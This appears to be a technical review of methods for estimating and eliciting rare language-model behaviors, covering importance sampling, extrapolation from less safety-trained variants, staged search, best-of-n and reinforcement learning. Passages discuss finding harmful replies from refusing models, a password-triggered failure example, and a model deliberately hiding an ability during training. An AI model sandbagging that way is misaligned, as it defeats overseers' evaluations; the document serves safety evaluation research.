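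They tested this on harmless events whose probabilities they could check, mostly whether a given token appears in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". For such events there is an elegant way to get a reference value. At each step, the model computes the probability that the next token will be the target, whether or not the software then picks it. Adding up these probabilities over the steps before the target first appears gives an estimate that is correct on average,

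Σ P(next token is the target | text so far), summed over steps where the target has not yet appeared.

Every continuation contributes to this sum, even those without the target. With about a million continuations, Yang and colleagues measured a probability of 4 × 10^−9 to within 1%, although the chance that the token would appear in any of them was about 0.4%. A tester with access to these probabilities would need no other method for a behavior as simple as one token. But most behaviors can be judged only from the whole reply, so the methods under test could record only whether each continuation contained the target.

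The experiments covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both tiny by current standards. The main criterion required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For ten-token continuations from GPT-2 and probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the trained proposal needed about 350 draws on average. Plain sampling needed 87 million draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

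Training takes a fixed 38,400 draws and 300 updates. On one A100 graphics processor, this took three and a half minutes, while the 87 million plain draws would have taken more than four and a half days. Including training, the average reduction in work for events this rare was more than 800-fold at continuation lengths of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, and it held at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plot. The training isn't worthwhile for common events. Estimating the probability of one event, which was 0.26%, took about 59 times as much work as with plain sampling.

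The savings were much smaller for events that required several words. When three words had to appear in a given order, the best saving, including training, was 35-fold, and when they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold. An event that allows any order can happen in more ways, and the proposal has to cover them all. Individual estimates also remain rough. With 128 draws after training, the 95% range for GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7 was a factor of about 15 in either direction.

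Mean squared relative error, a standard accuracy measure, can favor methods that underestimate. For one of the rarest tokens, with a probability of about 10^−10, the estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement of all over plain sampling on this measure. An estimate can be at most 100% too low, so even an estimate of zero contributes only 1 to the error, while one that is 100 times the true value contributes 9,801. If the rare overestimates don't occur among the test runs, a method that misses most of the probability looks excellent. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

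These tests gave the method a nearly ideal score, the log probability of the target token. For a real failure, someone would have to design a score. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as whether an agent issues a delete command when the behavior being studied is deleting important data. In a small experiment, they used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate the probabilities of related events. The errors grew when other words also counted as hits, and when the event required additional words.

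They criticize Angell and colleagues' approach for needing examples of the behavior, which can be as hard to find as the behavior itself. The criticism is fair for a behavior that nobody can produce on demand, but weaker for harmful replies. Angell and colleagues derived the steering from lists of harmful and harmless requests, and the steered models readily produced the harmful replies they needed.

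### Extrapolating from a less careful variant

Developers often have versions of a model that had less safety training and rarely refuse. *Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, mixes one of these variants with the original model by combining the raw scores, or logits, that the two models give to every possible next token. The mixture is the variant at a setting of 0 and the original at 1. The tester measures how often the mixture shows the behavior at settings where the behavior is common, plots the logarithm of that rate against the setting, and extends a straight line to 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

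For example, if the rate is 10% at a setting of 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million for the original model, even though the lowest rate measured is one in a thousand.

One test used harmful requests, drawn from a standard set of 200, that the open model Qwen 3 4B had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many draws. It also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison drew directly from the variant, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

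The test shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. The straight line is an observed pattern with no theoretical justification, and it could bend beyond the measured range. More draws would not correct the resulting error, whereas importance sampling converges on the right answer with enough draws.

More generally, any method that relies on a variant can give a wrong estimate, because the variant may fail in different ways from the model under test. In the password example, the rate of plain-text passwords would fall steadily along the path, from one half to one in a million. The backwards passwords would stay near nine in a million throughout, too rare to notice at any setting the tester measures. The extrapolation would therefore give one in a million, which is ten times too low, the same error as with importance sampling.

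Such mismatches can be large. Xun and colleagues measured 25 nats between the base model's goblin reviews and those from a version with a system prompt. A version they trained on the base model's own goblin reviews came much closer, but they first had to find those reviews among millions of samples.

One proposed remedy is to limit how far the variant can depart from the original. At each token, the variant can give an option at most c times its probability under the original, and any excess goes to other options. If the product of these limits over the whole reply is C, no behavior can be more than C times as common as in the original. Suppose C is 1,000 and the limited variant shows the behavior in 5% of replies. The original's rate is then at least one in 20,000, and no importance weights are needed. A limit of 2 at each of 100 tokens would be useless, since 2^100 is about 10^30, so the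 variant has to depart from the original only at the few tokens that matter. Training the variant under this limit would push it toward failures that the original is already relatively likely to produce. The result is still only a lower limit on p, because it doesn't account for failures that the variant never finds.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

RareTrap, a method by Eshra and colleagues, estimates a rare behavior's probability without using the model's parameters or a variant of the model. It uses *subset simulation*, an engineering technique that writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, the chance that a reply reaches 6,000 tokens is the chance that it reaches a lower threshold, times the chance that it reaches a higher one given that it reached the first, and so on up to 6,000.

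The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. The length of the shortest of these 100 replies becomes the first threshold. The procedure then makes small random changes to the kept prompts to produce 900 candidates. If a candidate's reply is shorter than the threshold, the prompt it came from is counted again in its place. The procedure keeps the top tenth of the resulting 1,000 prompts and repeats these steps until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target length.

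For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 23.3% of replies reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 × 10^−4. This took 3,700 replies. The same number of plain draws would have had a 58% chance of including at least one reply that long, so the gain at this level is modest. It should grow quickly for rarer behaviors, because each further tenfold drop in probability requires only 900 more replies. Estimating a probability of 10^−9 would take roughly 8,000 replies, while plain sampling would need three billion for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

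Nobody has checked the method at probabilities that low. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four settings, with five runs each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claims about accuracy beyond the range of those comparisons.

The probabilities are also measured across prompts, not across repeated replies to a single prompt. The open models in the study used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one fixed reply. A formula derives each 40-token prompt from random numbers and a small model's vocabulary, and the prompts do not resemble what users write. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them at the start. Replacing the small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for forecasting what users will see.

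Sampling in stages helps only if the score rises as prompts get closer to producing the behavior. Reply length increases gradually, so it is sensible to start from a prompt with a 2,000-token reply when looking for one with a 6,000-token reply. But if a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, every prompt without the password scores the same. Harmfulness scores may have the same problem. Angell and colleagues' judge uses only five values, and if nearly all replies to a request are refusals with the lowest score, there is no distinct top tenth to keep. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates even for reply length.

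### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | What else it needs | Rarest probabilities in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Parameters | A formula for the input distribution | 10^−9, on models with up to four layers |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Parameters | Examples from which to derive the steering | About 10^−4 with a reference value |
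| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Parameters | A smooth score that rises toward the behavior | 10^−9, on simple word events |
| Logit path extrapolation | Scores for every next token | A variant that often shows the behavior | About 10^−5, for ranking requests only |
| Stages (Eshra and colleagues) | Replies only | A graded score and a way to vary prompts slightly | About 2 × 10^−4 |

A developer usually has the access that any of these methods requires. An outside tester with an ordinary account can use only the last method. Importance sampling from a variant could in principle work without access to the parameters, since it requires only the two models' probabilities for the tokens in each reply. However, many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

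Importance sampling reduces the number of draws most for the simplest behaviors. The 10^−9 results are for single tokens, while for replies judged harmful, the verified reduction is 10 to 20 times fewer draws at probabilities near 10^−4. With the same reduction at p = 10^−9, a 95% chance of seeing the behavior would still take at least 150 million draws. A larger reduction is plausible because importance sampling tends to help more as behaviors get rarer, but verifying it with plain sampling would take billions of draws and a judge that almost never makes a mistake.

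## How far can search at inference time reach?

The simplest way to search a finished model's outputs is to draw many samples and keep one that a checker accepts. Ten times as many samples will find a behavior a tenth as likely, which is only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats further from the base model.

To put this in money, we need an output length and a price. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, report that the small open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 600 tokens on average when answering competition mathematics problems. At that length and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a 95% chance of at least one hit costs:

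| Per-sample probability | Distance in nats | Draws | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 6.9 | 3,000 | 1.8 million | $1.80 |
| 10^−6 | 13.8 | 3 million | 1.8 billion | $1,800 |
| 10^−9 | 20.7 | 3 billion | 1.8 trillion | $1.8 million |
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 3 trillion | 1.8 quadrillion | $1.8 billion |

Token prices affect the reach of search less than one might expect. If tokens became 100 times cheaper, the same budget would extend the search by 4.6 nats. Using an agent that writes 60,000 tokens per attempt would cancel that gain.

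### When the checker makes mistakes

The table assumes that checking is free and never wrong. Suppose instead that the checker accepts a share t of the hits and a share f of the misses, where f is its *false-positive rate*. Out of all draws, a share pt are accepted hits and a share (1 − p)f are accepted misses, so the share of accepted outputs that are real hits is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 10^−6, f = 10^−3 and t = 1, this is about 0.1%. The search appears to succeed after about 1,000 draws instead of a million, but 999 times in 1,000 the checker has wrongly accepted a sample.

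Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if we pick at random among the accepted outputs, the chance of getting a real hit is the share above times the chance that the checker accepts anything. More draws bring the chance of an acceptance closer to one but don't change the share. Iyengar also shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most nf in n draws, so a checker with f = 10^−3 lowers it by at most one percentage point over ten draws. But finding a behavior of probability p takes about 1/p draws, so f has to be well below p. When the two are equal, half of the accepted outputs are wrong.

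Language models used as judges don't err independently. If they did, two judges with f = 10^−3 each would together have f = 10^−6. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority rejected more of the wrong answers than a single judge did. With 64 draws per question, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

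Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied false positives in programming. They drew at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's own tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of those were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of draws would let those models match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

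Iyengar's figures for the same benchmark seem to show the opposite trend, with f rising from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Both trends can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, even if each one is more likely to pass. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

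Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop trying if wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was at most five attempts per problem for all four models in that comparison, even with free computation. For some models, the best limit was much higher when wrong programs did less harm. Later attempts are worth less because the model solves the easy problems early, and a larger share of the programs accepted for the remaining problems is wrong.

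*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses this with Bayes' rule. If a share α of the outputs for a problem is correct, a share ρ passes the checker, and the checker passes a share f of the wrong outputs, then (1 − α)f/ρ of the passing outputs are wrong. With f = 0.1%, that is about 1% when one output in ten passes and 50% when one in 500 passes. People who rechecked accepted answers found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated the errors.

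False positives don't limit a search for a formal proof, because the program that verifies the proofs has none. The search can continue for as long as there is money for more samples.

### Choosing the highest score

Many searches score outputs with a *reward model*, which is trained to predict how good an output is, and keep the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyzes what happens when the scores contain errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the base model's outputs, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, and in the worst case it does so for exactly the outputs that the reward model overrates. Even then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among the selected outputs is at most √n × ε.

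Suppose one reply in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and all other scores are accurate. Then ε is about 0.01. Best-of-100 picks a worthless reply 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time.

In best-of-n sampling, drawing more replies makes it likelier that a good one is available, but it also increases the effect of the reward model's error, ε. The shortfall from a target distribution is bounded by two terms, one that shrinks roughly like C/n and one that grows like √n × ε, where C is the average density ratio over the target's outputs. Even with the best possible n, this bound shrinks only like ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that best-of-n cannot do better in general.

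The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling instead of picking the highest-scoring output. It draws n outputs to compute a cutoff, then keeps a new output with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the cutoff. A setting β, chosen in advance, limits every density ratio to about 1/β, regardless of the number of draws. With the right β, the shortfall is at most on the order of √C × ε. No method that only samples and scores outputs can guarantee a shortfall smaller by more than a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as n grows, once n is large enough.

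The same result covers yes-or-no checkers. If a checker accepts every hit, its mean squared error is about f, and if the target is the base model's own hits, C is 1/p. The guarantee is then √(f/p), which is useful only if f is well below p, the same condition as before. A more careful selection rule can therefore stop a search from getting worse, but it can't make up for a checker that errs more often than the behavior occurs.

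In the paper's experiments, the small model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to single draws, while InferenceTimePessimism left it about the same. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%. The comparison somewhat favored InferenceTimePessimism, because its results used the best β for each case, while best-of-n used a fixed n.

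Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, ask when the decline begins. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest score among the correct outputs and the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions, and correct outputs have the higher mean μ_c but the smaller standard deviation σ_c. Best-of-n then improves at first, but its accuracy eventually falls to zero, because extreme scores come mostly from the more variable group. With μ_w and σ_w for the wrong outputs, the two highest scores are level at roughly

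n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose the correct outputs' mean score is one point higher than the wrong outputs' mean. If the standard deviations are 0.7 for correct outputs and 1 for wrong ones, the turning point n* is about 260. If they are 0.8 and 1, it is about 270,000, so an error of 0.1 in estimating the spread moves the turning point about a thousandfold. The formula also leaves out p, which matters for rare behaviors. With p = 1/1,000, it takes about 1,000 draws to get the first correct output. By then the best wrong score is typically 3.2 points above the wrong outputs' mean, while a typical correct score is only one point above it.

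### Checking each step

Every method described so far judges only finished outputs. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. An attempt at the whole task succeeds with probability 10^−10, so success takes ten billion attempts on average. But if we can check each step as soon as the model writes it, and retry only that step when it's wrong, each step takes ten tries on average and the whole task takes about 100.

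The successful outputs are 23 nats from the base model whether we sample whole attempts or check each step separately. Sampling whole attempts takes about e^23 (10 billion) attempts, while checking each of the ten steps takes about 10 × e^2.3 (100) single-step samples. With a single check halfway through, the task takes about 200,000 half-length attempts. In general, the probabilities of the steps multiply within a stretch that has no checks, and the numbers of samples needed for separately checked stretches add.

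This saving depends on a check that shows whether the work so far can still lead to success, not just whether it looks sensible. We also have to be able to return to the last good step, which is easy with text, but an agent can't unsend an email. Finally, the calculation assumes that getting one step right doesn't make the next one harder.

An imperfect check on each step can still help a great deal. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each right 10% of the time, and it retries each step until the check accepts it. If the check accepts every right step and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted step is right 53% of the time, and all ten are right in about one run in 610. Each run takes about 53 step attempts, so a success takes about 32,000 attempts on average, provided that a reliable final check identifies the successful run. The step check lowers the negative log-probability of a successful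 run from 23 nats to 6.4. If it accepted only 1% of wrong steps, about 42% of runs would succeed.

Some tasks give no signal of partial progress. A ten-digit passcode also has ten steps with a 0.1 chance each. Random guessing takes about 100 tries on average if the lock clicks at every correct digit, but ten billion if the lock responds only to the complete code. The staged estimates of Eshra and colleagues need a graded score for the same reason.

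### Blocks, particles and guides

*Blockwise best-of-n* applies the idea to ordinary text. It draws n versions of the next block of tokens, scores each one with a *value function*, keeps the best and continues from there. The value function is trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply.

Each choice of a block from n candidates can add at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of KL divergence, the same limit as for a single best-of-n selection. With n = 10, that is 1.4 nats per block, or 14 nats over ten blocks. This takes as many tokens as ten complete replies, while ordinary best-of-n would need about 3.4 million replies to move the model as far. But moving the model this far is useful only if the value function correctly predicts which openings lead to good endings. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, which credits the method to Mudgal and colleagues, reports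 that in practice it achieves similar reward and KL divergence to ordinary best-of-n with an n about ten times smaller.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps a population of unfinished replies, called particles. It extends and weights them all, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. Its goal is to sample from a specified target distribution rather than find the single best reply. Karan and Du describe a version by Zhao and colleagues in which a learned value function estimates the expected future reward of each unfinished reply.

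A perfect guide would remove the exponential cost entirely. Let g(s) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the text s, ends with a hit. Suppose we choose each next token x with probability

B(x | s) × g(sx) / g(s),

where B(x | s) is the base model's probability for x and sx is the text with x added. Over a whole reply, the values of g cancel except the first and the last. The first is p and the last is 1 for a hit, so each hit y has probability B(y)/p. This is exactly the base model conditioned on the behavior, and a single draw is enough to get a hit.

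The hard part is learning g. If p is 10^−9 and the training data are a million ordinary outputs, there will almost certainly be no hits, and every estimate of g will be zero. A guide can be learned if hits are common enough to appear in the data, if a graded reward is higher for replies that come close, or if examples come from another source. Otherwise, most of the computation needed to find the behavior only moves from search to training.

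### Power sampling

Karan and Du use the base model's own probabilities as the score, so they need no checker or guide. Their target, the *power distribution*, gives each output y a probability proportional to B(y)^α, usually with α = 4. An output that is twice as likely as another under the base model then becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to 1/4 applies the same power to each token separately, which is not equivalent to applying it to the whole reply. Suppose a model has one possible reply that begins with A, with probability 44%, and two that begin with B, with probability 28% each. With α = 2, the power distribution produces the A reply 55% of the time because it is the most likely complete reply. Sampling at temperature 1/2 produces it only 38% of the time because B is the more likely first token.

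To approximate the power distribution, Karan and Du build the reply in blocks. After adding each block, they repeatedly pick a random point in the text, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to the two versions' probabilities. With ten rewrites per block, this generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They report these accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

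| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling requires no training and nearly matches reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, already provides between two thirds and four fifths of the gain on each benchmark.

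Two follow-ups make the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) approximates the power distribution token by token and cuts latency more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo and matches or beats the original method's accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that any of these methods samples from the power distribution. With α = 4, Karan and Du's procedure rarely accepts a rewrite that is less likely than the old text, so it behaves like hill climbing. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 particles, the effective number of particles fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. Talwar and colleagues also tried a much simpler search. Every 64 tokens, it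 keeps the four most likely of 16 unfinished replies and copies them. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this search scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

They also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This gave the best results of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini. The Qwen base model collapsed into giving very short replies during training, because a short text usually has a higher total probability than a long one. So the gains probably come from finding likely replies, and a sampler that matches the power distribution more closely may even do worse.

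On harder problems, the gains may disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's procedure to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. The procedure solved 10.0% of the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as standard sampling at temperature 0.6 and slightly less than greedy decoding. It solved 13.8% of the 30 problems from 2025, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of replies without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

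Power sampling is also poorly suited to finding rare behaviors, because it favors outputs that are already likely. If each correct output is a tenth as likely as each common wrong one, α = 4 makes it a ten-thousandth as likely. A high α can therefore lower the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. Talwar and colleagues found that pass@k for their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell as α rose, although α = 1.5 improved on the original model for large k.

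### Limits of the model and limits of the method

If a search checks only complete outputs, the number of samples it needs depends only on p, the base model's probability of producing a successful output, even if the checker is perfect. If the search can also check intermediate steps, the number of attempts depends on how p is divided among the steps. Suppose two ten-step tasks both have p = 10^−10. In the first, every step has a probability of 0.1, so checking each step reduces the search to about 100 step attempts. In the second, nine steps are nearly certain and one has a probability of 10^−10, so the base model still needs about 10^10 attempts at that step, and checking barely helps.

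Even the second task may be feasible if the rare step is a single token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, someone who can insert tokens into the reply needs at most 100,000 tries, however unlikely the right token is. The limit is much harder to get around when the rare step is an idea that takes a paragraph to express and shows no sign of being right until it is complete. A researcher with one successful output can get a first indication of which case applies by computing the base model's probability for each token and checking whether the low probabilities are spread out or concentrated in one place.

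False positives are a limit of the method, since a better checker removes them without changing the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that best-of-n needs good coverage of the target, but their result applies to complete outputs. A search that can check every step needs good coverage only of each next step, given the steps already completed.

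## Can reinforcement learning reach behaviors that sampling cannot?

Search leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, so each new success takes as many samples, on average, as the last. Reinforcement learning draws outputs from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded outputs more likely. It then draws the next batch from the adjusted model.

In GRPO, a widely used version, the program draws a group of outputs for each prompt and computes an *advantage* for each one:

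(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one output in a group of eight passes a pass-or-fail checker, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. In a group of 64, a single success has an advantage of 7.9. The rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly the update reinforces it.

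### Twenty doublings and the first success

Suppose a behavior has a per-sample probability of 10^−6, and each round of training doubles its odds. After 20 rounds the odds have grown by a factor of 2^20, or just over a million, and the model shows the behavior in about half of its samples. Five more rounds raise that share to 97%.

Each doubling also halves the number of draws needed for the next success. If every round needs one success, the rounds take about 1,000,000 draws, then 500,000, then 250,000, and so on, for a total of about two million. Making the behavior reliable therefore takes about twice as many draws as finding it once by sampling, and half of those draws come before the first update.

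Steady doubling is an idealization. Huang and colleagues analyze an ideal update that multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηr), where r is its reward and η sets the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With a pass-or-fail reward, each round multiplies the odds of success by e^η, so η ≈ 0.69 doubles them. If the base model needs C draws on average to produce a best output, the average reward after t rounds is within ln(C)/(ηt) of the maximum, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of C. But in their guarantees for more practical algorithms, the number of draws grows in proportion to C. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward can be much slower still, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to the success probability p when p is small.

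Reinforcement learning struggles to reach very rare behaviors because it must sample a success before it can reinforce one. If each draw succeeds with probability 10^−6, a batch of 10,000 draws has about a 1% chance of containing a success, so the first one takes about 100 batches on average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO provides no learning signal until then. If every output in a group fails, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if a model deliberately avoids showing an ability during training.

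Real training runs also spread their samples over many prompts. One set of experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 128 prompts per batch and eight outputs per prompt. At that rate, a problem with p = 10^−6 would yield a success about once in every 125,000 times it appeared in a batch.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it never solved in sampling if the model occasionally succeeds on other prompts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows this with an artificial task that uses two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string by one position and adding three to its first digit. Qu taught three small models each operation separately until they performed it almost perfectly, then tested them on 150 problems that combined the two. No model solved any of these problems in 64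 draws per problem. After 150 updates of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B still solved none, but Gemma-3-1B got 48% of its attempts right. Before this training, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 draws per prompt. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 draws, which was enough for training to start improving the model.

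### Ways around the first success

Demonstrations are the most direct remedy. Qu gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 worked examples of combined problems, which raised its success rate from zero to 6.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. With 300 examples, the rate was 75% before reinforcement learning and 99% after it. The examples only had to make the model succeed sometimes for reinforcement learning to work. In a harder version, where the models had never learned the second operation separately, 300 examples produced success rates of only 0.1% to 0.5%, which reinforcement learning raised to between 17% and 40%. Reinforcement learning did not help when the models had seen only 100 examples.

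Partial rewards can do the same without demonstrations. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for the final outcome from rewards for each step, which give the model feedback more often. In the earlier task with ten steps, each with a 10% chance of success, the model would earn an outcome reward once in ten billion attempts. With a reward for each correct step, it would earn one in the first step once in ten attempts. After training has made the first step reliable, one attempt in ten gets the second step right, and so on. The probability of completing the whole task still has to double about 33 times, but each new step takes only about ten attempts, on average, to succeed for the first time.

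A curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard, works in a similar way if learning to solve one level makes the next level easier. In both cases, training can reach behaviors that would not appear in any feasible number of complete outputs sampled from the base model. But this requires a series of improvements that the model can achieve, and rewards that favor each one. If the checker rewards steps that only look right, the model learns to produce those instead.

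### Do base models catch up?

Most reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming rewards only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues tested whether this gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They used pass@k to compare base and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

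Training can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@k at large k if it helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.05% of the time. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the second. Average pass@256 therefore falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

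Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they took 16 solutions by a trained model to each of two competition problems and measured how likely the base model was to write them, using *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most likely solutions. But an average per token can hide one very unlikely step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of 10^−6 adds 13.8 nats to the total negative log-probability but raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

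Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding before training but correctly afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This does not strongly support Yue and colleagues, because the problems were never hard for the base model, which got 23.5% of single attempts right and solved 60% of the problems within four attempts. The result shows that a wrong greedy answer is little help in estimating p. It has no bearing on whether training can reach behaviors with p = 10^−6.

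Some of the apparent gain from training comes from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. In another model, Du and colleagues counted correct answers both with and without the formatting requirement. A short training run raised the share of answers that were correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Training for 2,000 more steps raised the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve reasoning somewhat.

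### Lucky guesses

Large values of k also reward guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 23% chance of "solving" a problem in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A language model can do better by guessing only plausible numbers.

To check whether correct answers came from lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, which had success rates above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, although the AIME check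 covers very few problems. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

Guessing can still favor the base model in a close comparison, because a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 replies to an AIME problem, and the trained model gave 8.0. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. If even a few of the base model's extra answers were lucky guesses, the trained model may have been slightly ahead.

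### Evidence that the boundary moves

In ProRL, the best-known counterexample, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues measured such an expansion using a curriculum. They drew 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many draws the first success took. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that had taken a little over 32 draws and ten just beyond the 256-draw limit, before applying ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with seven or eight billion parameters.

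On two years of AIME problems and the MATH500 benchmark, the curriculum models' average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed to solve it. The curriculum models solved 226 of these.

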